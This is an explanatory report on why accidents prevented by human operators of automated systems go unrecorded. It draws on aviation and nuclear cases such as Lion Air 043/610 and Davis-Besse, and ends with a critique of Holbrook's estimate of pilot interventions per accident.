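# Why accidents prevented by operators go unrecorded, and what that does to counts of human and machine error

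## What counts as a save and what the accident record contains

An operator is a person who runs or supervises an automated system, such as a pilot watching an autopilot, a safety driver in a self-driving car, a technician in the control room of a nuclear power station, or a duty officer at a missile-warning post. Operators sometimes cause accidents, and after a bad one investigators may spend months establishing what the operator did. Operators also prevent accidents. If a pilot notices that the autopilot has begun its descent too early and levels off, the flight lands on time and nobody investigates. The accident record consists of the accidents and serious incidents that investigators have examined and catalogued. Regulators and manufacturers draw on it when deciding how much of a job to leave to people.

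The human-error share, an often-quoted figure, is the percentage of recorded accidents in which investigators name human error as a cause or contributing factor. According to the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and planners have used that number to justify aircraft with few or no humans in control. Whether the number justifies such aircraft depends on which events were recorded.

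### Interventions, near misses and saves

An intervention is any action by which an operator corrects, overrides or disregards an automated system, whether or not an accident was coming. A save is an intervention without which an accident would have happened. Many interventions are not saves, and an observer cannot tell from the action alone which ones are.

Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction while a cyclist is crossing. The safety driver sees no sign of the car slowing and brakes, and the car stops well short. Engineers later replay the drive without the driver's braking and find that the software had detected the cyclist and would have braked half a second later, stopping with four metres to spare. The driver's braking was reasonable, but it did not prevent a collision. If the software had instead mistaken the cyclist for a shadow and would have kept its speed, the same braking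 would count as a save. Both cases would look the same to the driver and to a bystander.

Whether an action counts as a save depends on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different, for example if a driver had not braked. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so calling something a save is always an inference, sometimes a very safe one and sometimes little better than a guess.

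A near miss is a broader category, covering any event that could have become an accident but did not, whether through skill, a machine safeguard or luck. If the cyclist had looked up and swerved, that would have been a near miss without any intervention. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, review the term's use across hazardous industries and find no generally agreed definition. They describe an accident as a sequence that starts with an abnormal event and passes through increasingly hazardous states until harm is done. Any sequence that stops short is an "accident precursor", and one that stops very near the end is a near miss. They acknowledge that where to draw the line is partly subjective. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, use a narrower definition, situations in which an accident could have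 happened without a "timely and effective recovery". The wider sense is safer for comparing people with machines, because the narrower one leaves no obvious place for pure luck and would make every near miss look like somebody's achievement.

### What sets off an investigation

*Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) sets out the international rules on which civil aviation events a state must investigate. It is the thirteenth edition of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. It defines an accident as an event that happens between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has got off, and that has one of three results: someone dies or is seriously injured (more than 48 hours in hospital, for example, or most kinds of fracture), the aircraft suffers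 damage that weakens it and would normally need major repair, or the aircraft is missing or completely out of reach. Damage to a single engine, small dents and ruined tyres do not count. The state where an accident happens must investigate it.

This definition does not include how close a flight came to disaster or what the crew did. If a crew lands a crippled aircraft with everyone alive but the airframe wrecked, the flight is recorded as an accident. Most people would call it a rescue, but it does not strictly count as a save, because an accident happened. If the crew had noticed the same fault early enough to land normally, the flight would have been an incident at most.

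ICAO does consider more than the outcome in one category, the serious incident, which involves "a high probability of an accident" and, according to a note to the definition, differs from an accident "only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents to aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg; for lighter ones this is only a recommendation. The first edition of the annex dates from 1951, but the rules for notifying and investigating serious incidents date from 1994, and the provision for aircraft above 2,250 kg dates from 2010.

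To tell a serious incident from an ordinary one, ICAO suggests asking whether the event could credibly have become an accident and what defences remained to prevent one. The incident was ordinary if several defences would have had to fail together for an accident to happen, and serious if few or none remained or only luck prevented the accident. The crew counts as a defence, as do procedures, air traffic control, alarms and backup systems. The assessor counts the defences that worked or were still in place and ignores those that failed.

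In principle this should include true saves. If the pilot was the last thing between the aircraft and a hillside, few defences remained, and a flight into terrain "only marginally avoided" is among the listed examples of what may be a serious incident. In practice the classification depends heavily on which remaining defences the assessor credits. If the pilot corrects the early descent while the aircraft is still high, a second pilot, a controller and a ground-proximity alarm are still available to catch the error, so the event is an ordinary incident, if anyone records it at all. The alarm might have been faulty, but nobody will find out, because the pilot acted first. The earlier and more smoothly an operator corrects something, the more untested defences remain, and the less serious the event looks.

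The American rules follow the same pattern. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988) defines an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage. Airlines and other aircraft owners (which both sets of rules call "operators") must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal investigating agency, of any accident and of certain listed incidents. Most of the listed incidents are equipment trouble, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The list also includes some collisions that crews averted, such as when pilots had to obey an automatic collision warning to escape a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft, or had to act at once to avoid something on the runway. An accident requires a written report within ten days, with a statement from every crew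 member fit to give one, but a listed incident requires a report only if the Board asks for it.

ICAO defines causes as the things that led to an accident or incident, and contributing factors as things whose absence would have made it less likely or less severe. Its chapter of definitions has no term for an action whose absence would have made the outcome worse. The narrative of a full investigation report may well describe a pilot's good judgement, but a tally of causes will leave it out.

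### The four cells

Any period of supervised operation, such as a flight, a drive or a night shift, falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the operator intervened and whether an accident happened.

| | Accident happened | No accident happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intervened | Investigators examine it. The intervention came too late, did too little, or caused the accident. | Some reports exist. Saves lie here, mixed with interventions that made no difference. |
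| Operator did not intervene | Investigators examine it. The operator missed the danger, or had no time or means to act. | Almost no reports exist. Routine operation lies here, with some near misses that luck or a machine ended. |

The human-error share comes from the left-hand column, which for airliners is close to complete. Nearly everything that happens falls in the right-hand column. Holbrook and colleagues note that for each accident studied closely, millions of flights go right and get very little attention.

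Reports from the upper right-hand cell consist of serious incidents and whatever operators choose to tell a voluntary reporting scheme. Saves are an unknown fraction of this cell, so even if a scheme captured every intervention, someone would still have to decide which ones had prevented an accident.

The lower right-hand cell has hardly any reports. Most of it is uneventful work, but it also includes cases where an alarm or automatic limit corrected an operator's mistake, and cases where an operator was tempted to override a machine but rightly held off.

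### Bullet holes and missing flights

Statisticians call it selection on the outcome when a case's result determines whether it can be studied. If investigators open a file only after an accident, every operator in the files failed to prevent one, including operators who had prevented others earlier. Collecting more files does not remove this bias, because the rule for opening them causes it.

The usual illustration is a story about Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked on American military problems in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Holbrook and colleagues tell the story this way, and argue that successful flights are aviation's areas without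 bullet holes, and that no map of failures exists for them.

In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Casselman found very little evidence in the sources for the most colorful details of the story. Wald's memoranda contain no advice on what the military should do. In a postscript, though, Casselman quotes a later recollection by W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. The core of the story is probably sound, but the dialogue is invented.

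The memoranda are more useful than the anecdote anyway, because they show what the inference needs. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, works through an invented raid by 400 planes. Of these 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives any single hit, and assume that earlier hits do not weaken it. The planes that came home with two hits are then a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, so 29 divided by q² gives the number that must have taken two. The same goes for the other groups. If enemy fire accounts for every loss, the groups must add up to the 160 planes that did not come home untouched:

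68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

Solving for q, the overall chance that a plane survives a hit, gives about 0.85. The engines make up 27% of the plane's surface, so if hits fall evenly, they should have about 54 of the 202 holes in the returning planes, but they have 39. The fuselage, with 35% of the surface, should have about 70 and has 78. Multiplying 0.85 by the ratio of observed to expected holes gives the chance of surviving a hit on each part, which is 0.61 for an engine and 0.95 for the fuselage.

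Wald points out that if every hole in the returning planes lay in one of two areas, the holes alone could not show whether the enemy never hits the other area or every hit there is fatal. He therefore assumes that the spread of hits is known beforehand, from the dispersion of the guns or from trial firing with dummy bullets.

Wald had data only on the planes that returned, whereas accident investigators have the crashes but lack most of the flights that landed safely. In both cases, the quantity being estimated (how deadly an engine hit is, or how much an operator's correction is worth) determines which cases are missing. The analogy holds to that extent, which is enough to show that the share of accidents attributed to human error cannot by itself measure how much operators add to safety.

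The comparison with Wald is limited because he had information that regulators lack. He knew how many planes set out, so he could count the missing ones, 41 in the example. Regulators know how many flights depart, but nobody knows how many dangerous situations ended well. Regulators also have no equivalent of the dummy bullets. To copy his calculation, someone would need to know how often machines go dangerously wrong and how often operators do, before either has had the chance to correct the other. Identifying a save also requires a judgement about something that did not happen, whereas a bullet hole can be observed directly.

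People have drawn three different conclusions from this gap in the record. The first is that the record understates how much operators contribute to safety, because investigators write up operators' failures and seldom their saves. The second is that accident rates (accidents per flight or per mile, from any cause) already reflect the saves, because each accident an operator prevents lowers the rate. The third is that the missing cases do not all favour operators, because the files also omit operators' mistakes that machines or luck made harmless.

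## Why an averted accident usually leaves no trace

For an averted accident to become known, the operator has to think it worth mentioning, someone has to write it down with the right details, the right person has to read it, and any data the machines recorded has to be kept until somebody wants it. Investigators do most of this work after a crash, but after an averted accident nobody does it unless the operator starts the process.

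### Where the trace gets lost

When a flight or shift ends safely, investigators learn that something went wrong only if someone reports it. This is true even of serious incidents, because officials can classify an event as serious only from what someone has told them. In most cases, then, the operator who prevented the accident also decides whether there will be any record of the event.

Many operators see nothing to report when they prevent a problem. Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at an American airport, and questioned air traffic controllers separately. When asked, the pilots could readily describe a specific unplanned event from routine work. They mentioned noticing that the controls did not feel normal, or asking for another runway before a problem developed, and several said that compensating for other people was part of the job. The researchers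 concluded that this attitude is a barrier to reporting, since operators regard adapting to disturbances as part of their normal work. Reporting schemes reinforce the attitude because they are designed to collect events that make flying less safe.

A study at a Dutch chemical plant suggests that operators rarely report mistakes they have corrected themselves. The plant had about 200 employees, and its near-miss scheme guaranteed that people would not be punished for what they reported. The scheme received two reports a day, yet when van der Schaaf and Kanse read a sample of 50, they found very few in which operators described their own errors, even ones they had put right. They therefore asked the workers on one shift to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one operators recorded 33 mistakes of their own that they had corrected, and said they would have reported three of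 them to the plant's scheme. Their reasons for not reporting the others included that everyone already knew about the confusing situation, that the scheme was not meant for such events, and that the mistake had had no consequences. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, which surprised some of the managers and safety staff. The operators also judged that the mistakes, if left uncorrected, would have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported.

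This was one shift at one plant, and the diaries covered the operators' own slips, not machine faults. But it shows that removing the threat of punishment is not enough to get recoveries recorded.

Elsewhere fear probably matters more. Reasons for not reporting in the research that van der Schaaf and Kanse reviewed include fear of discipline or of colleagues' reactions, the belief that management will do nothing, the acceptance of risk as part of the job, and the bother of filling in a form. One of the aviation papers they cite suggests that crews are less likely to report an error that nobody else saw. Reporting an averted accident is awkward for a similar reason, because the operator was often correcting his own earlier slip or had to depart from procedure to correct the machine. American flight rules let a captain break any rule in an emergency, as far as the emergency requires. That protects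 late interventions better than early ones, because a pilot who departs from procedure before the danger has developed cannot cite an emergency.

The operator's superiors may have their own reasons to keep quiet about an averted accident. It exposes a fault in something that a designer built or a manager approved, and the report usually goes to people in the same organisation. Evidence for this motive is thin because people seldom put it in writing. The best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983. His superiors reprimanded him over an incomplete logbook, and military secrecy kept the episode from the public.

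Even when somebody writes a report, it may go to a department that cannot use it, or it may list the side effects of a fault and leave out the symptom that matters. The cockpit voice recorder may not fill the gap, because it keeps only the last couple of hours of sound. All of this happened to one aircraft on one night in October 2018.

### Lion Air flights 043 and 610

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a repair to a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX whose pilots had complained of failing speed and altitude displays. On 28 October, an engineer at Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer said it had passed its installation test, but the photographs offered as proof showed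 a different aircraft.

The MAX had a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the sensor shows too steep an angle, MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned it.

Flight 043 left for Jakarta that evening with 182 passengers. Just after take-off the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued until landing about 96 minutes later. Another warning showed that the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed. The captain compared the displays, decided his own was wrong and gave the controls to the first officer. As the captain looked down for the checklist handbook, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told him the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise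 the nose, and the first officer replied that the column was heavy.

Pilots can trim the stabiliser with a switch to take the load off the column. The captain then noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming the nose up, the stabiliser moved nose-down again within seconds. After three rounds of this, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which pilots have a memorised drill, and about eight minutes after take-off he used the two switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric trim. A few minutes later he switched the trim back on. The nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he cut the trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

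Few averted accidents leave evidence this good. The captain showed what was pushing the nose down by switching the trim on and off, and the next morning another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and never used the switches. But the switches do not fully explain why the captain's flight landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, who met a similar fault in March 2019, also used them, found that they could not trim by hand, and crashed.

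The crew continued to Jakarta. They had worked through three checklists, none of which told them to land at the nearest suitable airport, and the weather ahead was good. KNKT called the decision highly unusual. Of 30 flights with a shaking control column that Boeing recorded between 2001 and 2018, 21 turned back, three diverted and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. People ask questions when an aircraft turns back, but this one landed in Jakarta as planned, at 22:56 local time. After landing, the crew moved the trim switches from off back to their normal position, which removed a clue for the engineer.

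The captain told the engineer about the trouble and wrote in the maintenance log that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on for the system that gives the controls their feel. He left out the shaking column because he thought the airspeed fault had caused it. He also left out the runaway stabiliser, the switches and the hand trimming. KNKT attributed these omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected, and pointed out that the rules require captains to log all known or suspected defects.

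Working from that entry, the engineer followed the procedure for disagreeing altitudes, flushed part of the air-pressure system on the captain's side, ran a test and released the aircraft. According to KNKT, the procedures for the logged symptoms told engineers to look at the angle-of-attack sensors but not to check their readings, so they could not have revealed the fault. The crew would most likely have logged an alert that the two sensors disagreed, and the alert would have led to the right check. But a software error kept it from working on aircraft without an optional indicator. Boeing knew of the error, judged that it did not affect safety, and had scheduled the correction for the next display update.

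That night the captain went beyond the required log entry and filed an air safety report with the airline. It described the key symptom but attributed it to an older function, the speed trim system, which he wrote was "running to the wrong direction". He suspected that the difference in speeds was the cause. His manuals did not mention MCAS, so he could hardly have named it. The safety department did not process reports until office hours and acknowledged this one at about 08:30, two hours after Flight 610 crashed. The captain also sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and who took it for an everyday technical problem and did not ask for details.

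KNKT concluded that flight 043 had been a serious incident, which Indonesian law required it to investigate. Nobody at the airline recognised it as one, because the pilot's short report left out the shaking column, the switches and the struggle to control the aircraft. He was tired and did not know what had happened when he wrote the report, yet the legal duty to investigate depended on it.

Even the count of repeated faults depended on what crews wrote. The flight data recorder showed the earlier display failure on three flights, but crews had logged it only twice. A defect counted as repetitive at the second occurrence within 30 days under Lion Air's manual, and at the third under its maintenance contractor's manual.

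Flight 610 took off at 06:20 with 189 people on board. The voice recorder did not pick up the pilots discussing the previous day's defects. The column shook, the readings disagreed, and the automatic trim pushed the nose down at least 26 times. The captain kept trimming it back up but did not tell the first officer. When he handed over the controls, the first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about a minute later, killing everyone on board.

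No one read the flight data recorder's record of the previous night's flight until after the crash. Fortune (2018) reported less than four weeks after the crash that another crew had faced an identical set of failures on that flight and landed safely. Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator, said he would like to know why one crew could cope and the next could not. Part of the answer is permanently lost, because the voice recorder held two hours and four minutes of sound, all from the morning of the crash. The conversation in which the first crew worked out the fault survives only in their recollections. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the final report's list of contributing factors, which includes the first crew's flight because of its missing log entries, not because of the flying that saved it.

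A fuller report of flight 043 would have warned about more than one sensor, because the crew's recovery was also evidence that Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond. Following official guidance, Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a sudden fault of this kind within three seconds. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because pilots would trim them out. The design therefore relied on pilots to correct the fault. The crew of flight 043 did pull on the column within two or three seconds, but they took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, even though a third pilot was watching and they knew the sensor had been replaced.

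### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The Lion Air warning might have been passed on if there had been a full investigation, but the warning in the nuclear case was lost even though there was one.

Davis-Besse is a power station in Ohio with a reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve opens if the pressure climbs too high. In September 1977 the valve opened and stuck. The pressure fell, as in any leak, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. Operators had learned that a high level meant the system held plenty of water. A high level is misleading when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, because water surges up towards the opening while steam forms lower down.

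The operators at Davis-Besse relied on the water level reading. According to the Kemeny Commission's 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, they "improperly interfered" with the emergency pumps that inject cooling water at high pressure. About 20 minutes after the relief valve had stuck, they stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line. The incident had no serious consequences.

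The operators found the leak in time to prevent an accident, but they had also made the mistake of cutting back the cooling while the leak was still open. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which left much less heat to remove. Anyone who looked only at the outcome could have filed the event as proof that the crew knew what to do.

At least one person at Babcock & Wilcox seems to have read it that way. Both the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had investigated the event. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes what followed inside the company. On 1 November 1977 Joe Kelly, an engineer, sent round a polite memo proposing that the company tell its customers about the event. Frank Walters of Nuclear Services, the department responsible for operator training and procedures, replied sarcastically that the operators had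 done the right thing, since everything had come out all right. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling, tried again with a much stronger memo. Devanney writes as a polemicist, and his suggestion of a turf war is a guess at people's motives. But his dates fit the official findings of the Kemeny Commission, which also refer to an internal memorandum that a company engineer wrote more than a year before the accident.

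Neither memo led to a warning. The Commission found that before the accident nobody had drawn the power companies' attention to the correct operator actions. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was from the same manufacturer and was running close to full power. The operators saw the pressuriser level rise and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators in Ohio had done. This time more than two hours passed before anyone closed the block valve, and much of the core melted.

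Operators needed to know only that a rising water level together with falling pressure can mean a leak, and that they should leave the pumps running. The record of the 1977 Davis-Besse incident showed a faulty valve and a crew that had dealt with it. The people who saw the danger in the crew's first response worked in a different department from those who wrote the instructions. The Kemeny Commission later described the incident as having foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. It found that the companies involved had failed to gather enough safety information, analyse what they had, or act on it, and it found a similar problem at the regulator. Hardly anyone outside the industry had reason to know of Davis-Besse until reporters and investigators asked how Three Mile Island could have happened.

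From these accounts, fear of blame seems to explain little of this. Embarrassment may have played a larger part, because to act on Kelly's memo, the training department would have had to tell its customers that their operators had learned to trust a misleading gauge.

### The approach to Dulles

On 1 December 1974 Trans World Airlines flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still more than 40 miles away. The pilots took this to mean they could go straight down to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The controller assumed they would keep clear of the ground until they were closer. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had descended too early, and that unclear procedures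 had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what.

Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same high ground. Unlike the captain of flight 043, the crew had described their mistake fully enough for others to learn from it. United had recently set up an internal scheme that encouraged pilots to report such incidents, and the company warned its own crews. There was no established channel for passing the warning to other airlines, and TWA's pilots did not receive it.

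So the event had left a record, but only inside United. The crew's willingness to report that they had nearly flown into a hill suggests that the airline had dealt with the fear of blame reasonably well. But a rival airline's pilots had no access to the file, and a national reporting system, founded soon after the crash, was meant to close that gap.

The case is weaker evidence about operators than the other two. No automated system had failed, and the usual account does not make clear whether the United pilots spotted their error or happened to clear the ridge. It was certainly a near miss, but that is not enough to call it a save.

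### Why these cases cannot be counted

All three cases are known because a disaster followed. Investigators went back to flight 043 because the same aircraft crashed the next morning, to Davis-Besse because the same mistake later led to a reactor melting elsewhere, and to the United flight because the same mistake later led to other people's deaths. If the engineer in Jakarta had replaced the faulty sensor, flight 043 would have remained a routine entry in a maintenance log, and the pilots might never have learned what they had overcome. Nobody can work out from these three cases whether dozens or many thousands of other saves have gone unrecorded.

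The selection also makes reporting look less effective than it may be. When a crew reports a fault properly, a mechanic repairs it and no accident follows, there is no disaster to draw attention to the case, so stories like these leave it out. United's own pilots, who did get the warning about Dulles, are one such case, though nobody knows whether any of them would have made the same descent without it.

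## The view that the record undercounts operators

Several safety researchers think operators must prevent a great many accidents without leaving any record, and that regulators and designers are wrong to plan as if this never happened. Nobody can count these cases, and most of the researchers argue from how people do complicated work. Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA, has also estimated the number, and the British pilots' union has taken up his estimate.

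### Why work usually goes right

The best-known terms for this view come from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher. He calls the traditional approach Safety-I, in which an organisation is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so safety staff look for the causes of each failure and try to remove them. Holbrook and colleagues, who built their 2019 NASA report on Hollnagel's ideas, point out that under this approach the managers of a perfectly safe system would have nothing to measure. Airlines are already close to that point. Where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, it can take up to six years for a single safety measure's effect to show in the accident figures.

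Safety-II, Hollnagel's alternative, is the study of why work usually goes right. He argues that it does because people keep adjusting what they do to the conditions they meet, which no designer or procedure writer can fully foresee. When a designer overlooks something, the operator compensates, usually without anyone noting it. If the operator one day fails to compensate, investigators attribute the failure to human error.

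Holbrook and colleagues illustrate how practice differs from written procedure with a study of more than ten million flights into 32 American airports. The published arrival routes set a track and a series of heights, and only 12.4% of flights stayed within a mile of the track and 300 feet of the heights. Accidents are so rare that practically all the other flights must also have landed safely. Flights can therefore depart from the procedure and be safe, but the study does not show that departing from it made them safer. Holbrook and colleagues say the reasons for the departures are an open question, and that some crews may have been avoiding storms. They also treat Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary, and do not propose to stop investigating accidents.

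Richard Cook, an American anaesthetist, made a similar argument from medicine in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He held that practitioners always do two jobs at once: they produce whatever the system exists to produce, and they defend it against failure. Outsiders tend to notice the production while things go well, and the defence only after it has failed to prevent an accident. Cook also described every action by a practitioner as a gamble, because nobody knows how it will turn out. People easily see this after an accident but rarely after a success. If he is right, some of the "errors" in the accident record are decisions that the same people had made many times before with good results.

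The British psychologist James Reason, who spent much of his career studying error, wrote about people as both hazards and heroes in *The Human Contribution* (2008). His examples of what the subtitle calls "heroic recoveries" include the return of the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft. Such cases are good evidence that operators prevent disasters, but not of how often they do. They became famous because something visibly broke, and a few of the aviation examples count as accidents under ICAO's definition because the aircraft was wrecked. Hollnagel and Cook make a larger claim, about ordinary days on which nothing seems to happen.

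A working group of American regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and academics also supported this claim in a 2013 report on how crews use cockpit automation. The report is usually cited as PARC/CAST (2013), after the two advisory bodies that set up the group, the Performance-Based Operations Aviation Rulemaking Committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It found that pilots frequently reduce risks and that "the aviation system is designed to rely on that mitigation". For instance, some holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and the system relies on pilots to check them against a chart. Regulators sometimes approve less precise equipment, assuming the crew will catch its errors. Boeing's engineers made the same kind of assumption about MCAS.

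This may be the strongest argument for the view, because it does not depend on counting anything. If a design uses the pilot as a component, removing the pilot changes the design, whatever share of accidents involved human error. The working group worried that people who look only at pilots' errors will change the system without protecting what pilots do well. It also noted that hardly anyone collects data on what pilots do well.

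### Holbrook's estimate, line by line

The number comes from Holbrook (2021), *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, a short paper for an aviation psychology symposium. He used four inputs to show how small a part of pilots' work the accident record covers.

Boeing's annual statistical summary supplies two of the four inputs: 244 million commercial jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, and 388 accidents. The third is the human-error share. Holbrook cites the usual range of 70% to 80%, from a 2003 book by Wiegmann and Shappell, and uses 80%. The fourth is a PARC/CAST finding that pilots intervene to manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, a webinar by another NASA researcher (Barshi, 2025), shows the full table that follows from these inputs.

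| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human action credited or blamed | 310 | 48,799,922 | 48,800,232 |
| No human action credited or blamed | 78 | 195,199,690 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 388 | 243,999,612 | 244,000,000 |

The 310 accidents involving pilot error are 80% of the 388 accidents. The other 243,999,612 departures had no accident, and 20% of those is about 48.8 million. Dividing 48.8 million by 310, Holbrook concludes that pilots step in to keep a flight safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which a pilot's error contributes.

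The table's top row mixes two kinds of flight, so the table does not simply cross operator intervention with accidents. The accident cell holds flights where somebody's error contributed, including those where the crew missed a danger and did nothing, while the no-accident cell holds flights where the crew dealt with a fault. A pilot who made a serious mistake but avoided an accident does not appear in the top row unless the aircraft also malfunctioned.

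The same result can be written in one line:

ratio = (0.20 / 0.80) × (243,999,612 / 388) = 0.25 × 628,865 ≈ 157,000

So the estimate is the number of safe flights per accident divided by four. If manufacturers halved accidents by building more reliable engines, and the two percentages stayed the same, the estimate would double even if pilots did nothing more.

Some of the inputs are imprecise. With a human-error share of 70%, the ratio would be about 180,000. The share comes from civil and military aviation combined, while Boeing's accidents involve commercial jets. It also covers human error in general, which may be a mechanic's or a controller's, while Holbrook's conclusion is only about pilots.

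A note to Holbrook's table defines an accident as the loss of the aircraft, at least one death, or both. That doesn't seem to fit the table's 388 accidents in 244 million flights, or 1.6 per million, because the same paper puts the current rate of aircraft losses well below one per million. Fatal accidents are rarer still. The 388 therefore probably includes aircraft that were badly damaged and later flew again. Counting only losses and deaths would make the ratio larger, perhaps 250,000 or more.

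None of this weakens Holbrook's argument much, since it would hold even with a factor-of-two error in either direction. The 20% figure matters much more, because it determines what kind of events the 48.8 million are.

### Where the 20% comes from

PARC/CAST took the figure from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers join a sample of an airline's ordinary flights and use a standard form to record what happens. The LOSA Collaborative, which holds the results, gave the working group combined data from 9,155 flights around the world. Observers had recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat" on 20% of those flights.

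The group defines a threat as something that can complicate a flight and may reduce its safety margins. A malfunction is equipment that fails to work or works improperly. The form's category was wider and included any anomaly the crew detected in the systems, engines, flight controls or automation, as well as items on the minimum equipment list "with operational implications". An aircraft may legally depart with equipment on that list out of order. A crew that set off knowing that one air-conditioning unit was broken, and planned to cruise lower because of it, could therefore fall within the 20%.

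The observers counted flights with a fault that mattered to the crew, whether or not the crew acted on it. The wording changed as others used the figure. By 2019 Holbrook and colleagues were writing that 20% of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and the 2021 paper says that pilots "intervene to manage" them. The change has some basis, since PARC/CAST itself says that crews have to deal with malfunctions and regularly use checklists to do so. But the 20% includes failures of every severity, without separating lost engines from nuisances.

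The working group also studied 26 accidents and 20 major incidents. Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents, slightly below their frequency on ordinary flights. This may be because most malfunctions are minor, or because crews handle the serious ones so well that few end in an accident. The comparison is also rough, as PARC/CAST warns, because the group picked accidents that involved control of the flight path, and because investigators and cockpit observers do not record the same things.

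Malfunctions appeared in more than half of the major incidents, and PARC/CAST regards these as cases in which pilots successfully dealt with the risk. In at least eleven events, a competent crew faced a serious failure and a formal board documented it. These events are far better candidates for saves than anything in the 20%, but they are few.

The 20% figure is surely too low as a count of interventions. Observers noted bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights, and only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first planned it and entered it in the flight computer. BALPA, the British pilots' union, quotes the 157,000 and argues that the true rate of successful intervention is "likely to be far higher" because the figure covers only malfunctions. That is right for interventions, but adding every detour around a cloud would make the total much larger without showing how many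 accidents pilots had prevented.

### Crediting people with every safe flight

Barshi goes further than BALPA. In his webinar he calls the 157,000 conservative and prefers a ratio of 628,865 to 1, which is all flights without an accident divided by all accidents. He reasons that because people designed, built, maintained and flew the aircraft, human limitations contribute to every accident and human capabilities to every success. He adds that pilots intervene in some way on every flight.

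This is a fair reminder that flying is a human achievement, but it does not work as a measurement. Once people get the credit for every flight and the blame for every accident, both percentages in the formula become 100% and cancel out, leaving only the inverse of the accident rate. The formula would give the same ratio for a fleet of pilotless aircraft with 388 accidents in 244 million flights, or for the wings, since no flight can arrive without them.

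Holbrook's smaller number is the better one for this reason. It at least starts from something that observers saw happening on particular flights.

### Interventions that nobody studies

The estimate does show that crews constantly deal with faults and that hardly anyone examines how. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from an American pilots' union, likewise calls pilots' part in routine safety "largely unstudied and underrecognized". Most airlines' monitoring programmes record every flight, but according to Holbrook their analysts often look only at flights that broke a preset limit, such as landing too fast. Simulator experiments depend on measuring errors, so when a crew copes well the experimenters may have to invent far-fetched scenarios to produce some. Safety specialists have agreed terms for errors but not for the actions that prevent accidents. Mumaw, Billman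 and Holbrook (2021), in *How Do Different Knowledge Frameworks Help Us Learn from Aviation Line Observations?*, add that pilots call this skill "airmanship", but that few people have spelled out what it consists of, which makes it hard to teach.

PARC/CAST ran into the same difficulty. It had experts code over 2,200 written accounts of flight phases in which observers had rated a crew's handling of the automation as either outstanding or poor to marginal. For the stage before take-off, nearly 40% of the outstanding ratings included too little information to tell why the crew had earned them. Many of the others described crews who had simply followed the standard procedures properly. The working group found this worrying because it suggests that observers expected less of crews.

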